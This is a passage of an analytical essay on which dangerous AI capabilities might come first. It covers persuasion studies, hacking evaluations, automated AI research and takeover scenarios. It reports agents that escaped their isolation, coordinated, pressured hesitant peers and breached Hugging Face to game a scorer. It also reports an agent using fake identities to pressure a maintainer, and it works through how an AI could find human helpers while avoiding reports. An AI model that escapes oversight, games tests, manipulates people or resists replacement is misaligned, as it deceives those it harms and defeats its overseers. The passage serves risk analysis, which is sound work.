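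Governments have started to strengthen the other layers. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as access to their models.

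Early detection could greatly raise the danger threshold. If cases of a disease doubled every week, finding it ten weeks sooner would mean facing about a thousandth as many cases. AI may help with detection, and it may also help design a vaccine in days. Safety trials, manufacturing and distribution would take much longer, and an attacker can skip the trials. Attackers could therefore gain more than defenders from the same improvement in AI, unless governments prepare the slow parts of the response in advance.

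## How strong AI persuasion is and how far it could go

An AI without robots needs people to do physical work for it, such as running laboratory experiments or building data centres, and to change laws. How much it could get them to do depends on what its persuasion can change. Persuasion can change survey answers fairly easily, but this is of little use to an AI seeking power. Changing people's willingness to do something harmful would be far more useful, though it is much harder to study.

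### Four meanings of superhuman persuasion

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean being better than any person at changing a stated opinion, at keeping it changed, at getting someone to act, or at getting someone to act against their own interest. An AI could be superhuman at one of these and not the others. For example, a chatbot that argues for a new supplier might get a company's treasurer to say she agrees, to still agree six months later, to sign a contract, or to sign one that ruins the company and ends her career. Altman did not specify which he meant when he forecast superhuman persuasion in 2023.

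People can act against their own interest because they are deceived, like a fraud victim who thinks she has found a bargain, or while knowing what they are giving up, as a cult member might. An AI might not need either kind of control, since many people will run an errand for money without asking what it is for.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most of the evidence is about stated opinions. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested what makes an AI more persuasive. It measured how far a conversation of about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models moved the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults on a 100-point scale. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The study included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people.

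| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same software with commercial models | 0.6 |
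| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size affects persuasion less than many people expected. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, and if the trend continued, doubling that effect would take about four million times as much computing power. Training a model to persuade after its initial training takes far less. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model, which someone could run without a large data centre, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The finding supports Christiano's view that the order in which AI masters capabilities depends partly on what developers choose to train, and it means that a group with little money could also choose to train for persuasion.

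The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

Accuracy suffered as a result. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that tries to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

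Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the best methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark described, which compared AI with human persuaders. Each participant had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and wasn't told which it was. The first three experiments measured participants' opinions on ten British policy questions and compared them with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

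| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policy questions they expected to argue best. Later, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. The average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's ability in the first two experiments, and nobody's estimate was higher than the AI's.

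These results cover only a quarter of an hour, but they are some evidence against Cowen's remark that people are hard to persuade. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

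The format probably favoured the AI. Unlike a real campaign team, the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the trials did not test the influence of a friend or a trusted doctor. The lack of faces and voices may matter less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

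The frontier models in this contest moved people by about 13 points, slightly more than the 11.8 points for the March version of GPT-4o in the 2025 study. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the policy questions differed and the debaters had chosen theirs for being easy to argue. But compared with AI's progress on FrontierMath over roughly the same period, persuasion in short conversations seems to be improving much more slowly, or to be closer to its ceiling.

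### Voting intentions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a separate group (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at about four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections.

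Far fewer people changed whom they said they would vote for. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points. The differences in Canada and Poland were larger, between about 6 and 10 points, perhaps because more Americans had already made up their minds. In Canada, telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence greatly reduced its effect on support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, which fits the finding that much of the AI's persuasive effect comes from factual claims.

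Lin and colleagues measured stated intentions rather than actual votes, by asking people what they would do if the election were held that day. According to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this could make people more guarded, but real voters can also end the conversation, while people in a paid study have a reason to stay.

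The experiments did not include human persuaders either, and the comparison with advertisements depends on results from different studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by another team, tested both AI and advertisements in the same trial. In it, 5,267 people either talked to a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and the chatbot and the videos had practically identical effects.

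One explanation is that the models in the contest with debaters were mostly newer and were instructed to argue with facts. Another is that a campaign video may be more persuasive than a person typing, since professionals can polish it before anyone sees it. The result is a good reason not to assume that AI beats every form of human persuasion just because it beats people typing. The result also matters because overlapping teams, led by Hackenburg, ran both the *Science* study and the contest with experts, and drew participants from the same British survey pool.

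### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The effects look much weaker in a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the contest with experts for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead, so it was also better at changing opinions lastingly, but the lasting change was small. Cowen's doubt looks much more reasonable over this longer period.

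Most of these participants had only a few conversations, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up with frequent ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the total effect remains a month later. The effect would settle at about 9 points just before each conversation and 22 just after it. Repetition would probably make the arguments less effective, and people also hear from friends and opponents between conversations. Still, results from a few conversations may not apply to somebody who consults the same chatbot every day.

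### From opinion to action

Getting people to act seems to be a partly separate skill from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with people who talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

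The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with nearly 24 for an approach that let the AI choose among several techniques, such as helping people plan when and how they would act. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.5, so the two may still be related. But measuring how well an AI changes opinions clearly cannot replace testing its effect on behaviour.

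Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI looking for helpers might therefore have more success finding people who partly agree with it than converting its opponents.

Unlike the petition experiments, the last experiment in the contest with experts compared AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or an AI, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

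This is the best evidence that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act. But the act was giving a good cause a small sum that most people wouldn't miss. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, and they make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think this holds particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. Their prediction about persuasion is narrower than the one sometimes attributed to them, that AI will never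 be much better than people at persuasion in general.

None of the 2026 trials tests that prediction. Agreeing with a policy, signing a petition or giving away a few pence is hardly against anyone's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a stronger test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The trials also used individual persuaders without prepared text, while the prediction was made most confidently about teams with tools. Several debaters sharing a library of ready-made arguments might well have matched the AI's output.

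The trials do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness matters in only a few kinds of work, and that human persuaders already perform close to the best possible level. In typed conversation, the AI did better than every group of humans because it was faster. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that slow typing is a minor limitation, since they admit it is unclear how much to allow for limits such as a persuader's patience. If their prediction allows for slow typing, the tie between coached debaters and the slowed-down AI fits it fairly well. But an AI trying to gain influence in the real world would have no reason to slow down.

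A direct test would need participants to have something to lose. Researchers could give them a meaningful sum of money, let either an AI or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into a bad bet, and repay their losses afterwards. The bets would have to be large enough to worry the participants, and an ethics committee might object for that reason. Until someone runs such a test, the prediction about self-interest could be right or wrong.

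### Why a small advantage might be enough

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI might not need to outperform trained humans by much, or at all. It could talk to thousands of people at once, while a gifted human manipulator can work on only a few, and it could abandon those who resist and concentrate on the few who respond. A person working full-time would need more than four months to hold 3,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, but an AI with enough computing power could hold them all in an afternoon.

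Suppose an AI contacts 3,000 people with a request that each has a 0.1% chance of accepting. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%, so the AI has about a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. If each person also has a 1% chance of reporting the contact, it should expect about 30 reports. These figures are invented, and they assume that people decide independently, but they show how reach can replace skill:

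| People contacted | Chance that each complies | Chance of at least one helper | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 78% | 30 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 95% | 60 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | 3 |

An AI that is half as persuasive can make up for it by contacting twice as many people, though this also doubles the number of people who report it. In the trials, the AI's advantage over skilled humans was usually less than a factor of two. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each viewer.

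The reports are the weak point of this strategy. If the AI contacted people one at a time and the authorities could stop it after the first report, it would have only about a 9% chance of finding a helper first, because a report is ten times as likely as an acceptance. If nobody acted until the tenth report, the chance would rise to about 61%. If the reports went to different companies or countries, nobody might connect them for some time. But people warn each other, so later targets might be harder to fool.

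Seeming harmless is therefore at least as valuable to the AI as being convincing. If it could reduce the chance that each person reports it to 0.1%, it would have an even chance of finding a helper before the first report, without becoming any more persuasive. An ordinary job offer might be reported that rarely, but an obviously criminal request would not.

Approaching many people helps an AI only when many people can do what it needs. Thousands of people could receive a parcel or rent a server. But if only 20 officials can approve a particular action, and each has a 0.1% chance of complying and a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the AI has about a 2% chance of success and an 18% chance of being reported at least once. It would need to be far more persuasive with each person to influence such a small group. Political takeover by persuasion would be hard for a different reason, since it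 would probably require lasting influence over a large part of the public.

AI persuasion is also limited by access to people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can require users to prove who they are, and may do so more often as AI improves. Even when a message gets through, people may not give it their attention. Researchers can pay participants to have a long political conversation, but someone who receives an unexpected message outside a study can ignore it.

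### Dependence and pressure outside the trials

AI companies already have the access to people that an unknown persuader lacks. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, often about personal matters, and some become strongly attached to them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned this, but an AI trying to avoid replacement would benefit from having users who valued it enough to protest.

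Some people have also reportedly damaged their careers or relationships after long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged their delusions. They acted against their own interest, so short trials with strangers may miss an important way AI influences people. But these cases do not show that AI is better than humans at getting people to harm themselves, since cult leaders and fraudsters have done so for centuries. Some of those affected may also have already been mentally ill, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed.

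An AI could also deliberately use people's attachment to it. If several people with different skills each trusted the same chatbot, it could introduce them to one another and coordinate their work, even if it was no better than a likeable human organiser. Each person might see only a small and apparently reasonable task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported a more openly manipulative case in August 2026. An AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes a shared program includes, but the maintainer refused.

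The tactic did not depend on especially good arguments, because several invented people who seem to agree can make a request look more popular than it is, and an AI can create them with almost no effort. A maintainer is also an attractive target, because one approval can affect everyone who uses the program. One refusal is reassuring about that attempt, but we can't infer much from it about how often such pressure would work, partly because successful deceptions are less likely to be discovered. Requiring approval from a second person would help. If two maintainers decided independently and each had a 1% chance of giving in, the agent's chance of getting both approvals would be 0.01%. The protection would be weaker if the same invented crowd could pressure both.

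## Hacking and AI research as a third candidate

An AI that excels at science has to wait for experiments, and one that excels at persuasion has to wait for people to listen and then act. Hacking and AI research avoid much of this delay because they are software work. An AI can attack a computer on another continent over the internet, and it can test a new training method inside a data centre. Bostrom included both skills in his 2014 list of AI superpowers, but they received less attention in the later dispute over research and manipulation.

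Results also come quickly, especially in hacking, where an attempted break-in usually works or fails within minutes and a program can record which. In AI research, a small experiment may finish in hours, but a full-sized training run can take weeks. Both skills still depend partly on people, who own the computers and supply the power. Many break-ins also begin with somebody tricking an employee, so a hacker with no social skill would have fewer ways in.

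### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI's hacking skills since 2023. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

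AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on the first test could easily be chance. But a small improvement could also produce it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

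These networks were easier targets than most real ones because the model began with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate and tested ten professional security experts for comparison.

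| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, trend since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI's analysis of METR's results since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Models' hacking skill does not seem to be improving faster than their software skill in general, which fits the idea that much of it is a by-product of training them to program. If so, the developers' choices that Christiano points to offer little protection here, since a company that wants an excellent programmer may get an excellent hacker too.

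Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

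### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI has tested its models against better-protected software. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model the company had placed at this level.

A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and exploited two previously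 unknown ones.

These results are stronger evidence than results from a simulated network without protection, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. The "Critical" rating can also mislead, because it describes what a model can break into, not how many people would be harmed. Astra's rating does not show that hacking has crossed the danger threshold, which also depends on what the computers control and how quickly people can restore them or manage without them.

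Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated Critical needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. This is sensible for hacking, because a model could attack other systems from inside the company testing it.

Defenders can also use models that are good at hacking to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Such a head start lasts only until attackers have comparable models. AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking during most of 2025. It later measured a narrower gap after testing two newer ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

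### The Hugging Face incident

In July, AI agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face hosts models and data that AI developers share. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck figured out how to leave each other messages and get onto the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat.

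Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

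The incident partly answers a question that AISI's simulations left open, because Hugging Face had real defenders. They noticed and contained the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though they did not know who was responsible. OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

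The agents put pressure on each other, though they didn't have to persuade any human to help them. Some tried to recruit agents that had little time left, urging them to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would help the group. When one agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An AI with poor social skills might therefore get help from other AIs even if it could not get that help from people.

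Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asked whether humans became powerful through better ways of storing and sharing information rather than through greater general intelligence. If so, many mediocre hackers with a shared memory could be more dangerous than tests of single agents suggest.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but still calls it a "warning shot". The incident shows that AI can break into real, defended systems without human direction, but because the harm was limited, it doesn't show that AI hacking can cause a catastrophe.

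More capable models do not always behave this way more often. OpenAI later simulated the situation and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when it had no safeguards. Astra, a much better hacker, never tried. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a model might behave well because it recognises an imitation of a well-known incident.

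### How much AI research AI now does

AI research matters to the order for a different reason, since an AI that improves AI could raise every other skill. Anthropic began publishing an index of this work in September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

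Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. It had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 as the point at which an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as staff messages, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

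Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But they measure who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research and development overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, the work on which Claude collaborates would also have to go about 1.6 times as fast, assuming a tenth of all the work did not change.

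METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. That acceleration is large, but it is not yet the runaway growth that Bostrom describes. People are one limit on its pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

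OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim looks generous given OpenAI's later figures, which show that by October its agents could complete only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A system that needs help with most tasks of that length can still be valuable, especially if a company can run thousands of copies.

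AI does best when somebody else has already chosen the question and the method. In one test, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that AI's judgement about research is improving more slowly than its ability to run experiments.

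One can give these gaps too much weight. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR also doubted the report's staff survey, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to forecast how far the automation will go. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

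### Whether AI research could supply the other skills

An AI that was superhuman at AI research might give itself whatever other skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover story, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, an early AI takes over the work of improving itself and perhaps acquires all the remaining superpowers. It starts secretly preparing to act against people only after that. If that is right, the order in which the AI gained its other skills would matter little, because people would never face a hostile AI that had only some of them.

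If there is a general core of intelligence, as Yudkowsky seems to believe, an AI that improved its core would get better at engineering and manipulation together. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a core, because the AI could build a new module for each skill it lacked if it had enough information. Someone who doubts that a general core exists therefore still has to explain why an AI couldn't add the skills it needs one at a time.

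Human researchers have already used AI research to gain other capabilities, as when they built AlphaFold or made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. An AI could presumably do similar work faster. But both projects relied on large amounts of data, about proteins in the first case and people in the second, and an AI would need such data too.

The number of AI systems doing research could also grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the amount of research AI could do would grow 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. If AI did as much research as all human researchers at the start of a year, their combined research would be about 13 times as large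 by the end of it. The paper predicts that this would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

### What would slow it down

According to the same paper, progress would probably be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments, would speed up less.

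Social skill would also be slow to improve. AI companies have records of a huge number of conversations, which might be enough to teach a model to win a typed argument, but those records contain very little about how a particular minister or general makes decisions. A better learning method could get more out of each example, but it couldn't learn from events nobody recorded, so the AI would first have to observe ministers and generals for some time.

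Computing power limits even the work that needs no experiments, since an AI can think of new training methods much faster than people can build data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they reached limits such as the supply of power. At the recent rate of 4.5-fold a year, that growth would take about six years. More efficient methods could make up for some of the wait, but testing them takes computing power too.

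Hacking might remove some of these limits by letting an AI steal laboratory records, private messages or computing time. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters in July. But training a large model on hacked computers would be much harder to hide than a break-in, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

The effect on the order depends on how much of each skill's development has to wait for the outside world. In the earlier invented example, science became dangerous after four years and persuasion after six. Suppose that AI research makes everything except the waiting 20 times faster:

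| Share of the time that is waiting | Science becomes dangerous after | Persuasion becomes dangerous after |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 4 years | 6 years |
| 20% for science, 50% for persuasion | 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 50% for science, 20% for persuasion | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1% for both | 12 weeks | 19 weeks |

AI research could widen the gap a little, reverse the order, or reduce the gap to a few weeks. The order would hardly matter only in the last case, which requires almost no waiting in either field. That is hard to believe of laboratory science in 2026 or of influence over officials, but it may be nearly true of hacking. An AI that excelled at AI research would therefore probably become a much better hacker well before it became a great chemist or a great manipulator of governments.

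Much also depends on who directs the research. While people still decide what an AI works on, they can decline to have it build a better persuader or designer of viruses, but they would have to notice if it built one anyway. OpenAI took almost eight weeks, from late May to 20 July, to understand what its agents' messages could lead to. At the fastest rate in the table, a delay that long would leave about a month before science became dangerous.

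## How each order would change the form of a catastrophe

An engineered disease, a captured government and a worldwide wave of computer break-ins could all be catastrophes, but people would have very different chances of noticing, stopping and recovering from each. Which becomes possible first depends on which skill crosses its danger threshold first. The table compares three orders and a fourth case in which all the skills become dangerous at about the same time.

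| | Physical science first | Manipulation first | Hacking and AI research first | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human help needed | A few people, or an automated laboratory | Many people, some of them powerful | Little for a break-in, more for power and chips | Little |
| Dependence on human industry | Heavy after an attack, unless machines replace workers | Heavy throughout | Heavy until the AI gains other skills | Light only if it can build its own industry |
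| Speed | Slow preparation, then days or weeks | Years | Minutes for a break-in, months or years for the rest | Possibly days |
| Visibility | Low until the attack | The influence is visible, its purpose may not be | Break-ins often show, research inside a company may not | Low until the attack |
| Likely agent | A human user at first | An AI, or whoever controls it | Either | An AI |
| Recovery | Possible if enough people survive | Possible while people can still refuse | Likely after hacking alone | Unlikely |

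These are tendencies, and an AI with any of these skills could be more patient or more reckless than the table suggests.

How a catastrophe can be prevented depends partly on whether a person or an AI causes it. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose decisions cause the harm, and find that different catastrophes dominate at each level of power. With narrow systems, the danger comes mostly from people, through error, malice or a gamble for profit. An AI slightly above the human level might act for itself, for example by causing a disaster to escape its developers. Police can deter or arrest a human attacker, but an AI that acts for itself has to be stopped by its design, its developers or the security around it.

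### Physical science first

An AI that excelled only at physical science would probably be dangerous first as somebody's tool. It could supply the designs while a person supplied the plan, the money and the social skill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons this way: a person intends the harm, a capable AI helps, and few steps separate the weapon from the deaths. The paper compares such attacks to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had highly sophisticated equipment and knew how to use it. AI might let people with less equipment and skill attempt something worse, although the one laboratory trial so far found that it gave novices little measurable help.

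Misuse could well come before an attack by an AI acting alone, because it requires less of the AI. An AI acting alone needs goals that conflict with ours, the ability to plan over long periods and a way to get physical work done. A human attacker already has all three. But a person can direct only a few projects at once. They also have to buy things, recruit helpers and communicate with them, which leaves traces that investigators know how to follow.

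If the AI did act for itself, it might need only a handful of people, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario. Preparation could still take years if the experiments were slow, but the attack might take days or weeks. The catastrophe would then seem sudden to anyone who had not seen the research.

The chance of recovery depends partly on what the attacker wants. If a terrorist killed a tenth of humanity, it would be one of the worst disasters in history, but billions of people would be left to rebuild. An AI that wanted permanent control would have to deal with the survivors and then keep its computers running, which may be harder than the attack.

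### Whether an AI could do without human industry

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply today. An AI that killed those people might therefore destroy itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this dependence offers much less protection than it seems to.

Byrnes imagines that everyone on Earth drops dead at once, leaving one AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip attached to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots can build more robots from salvaged parts, and whenever they salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades. The robots would not have to be very advanced, since students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

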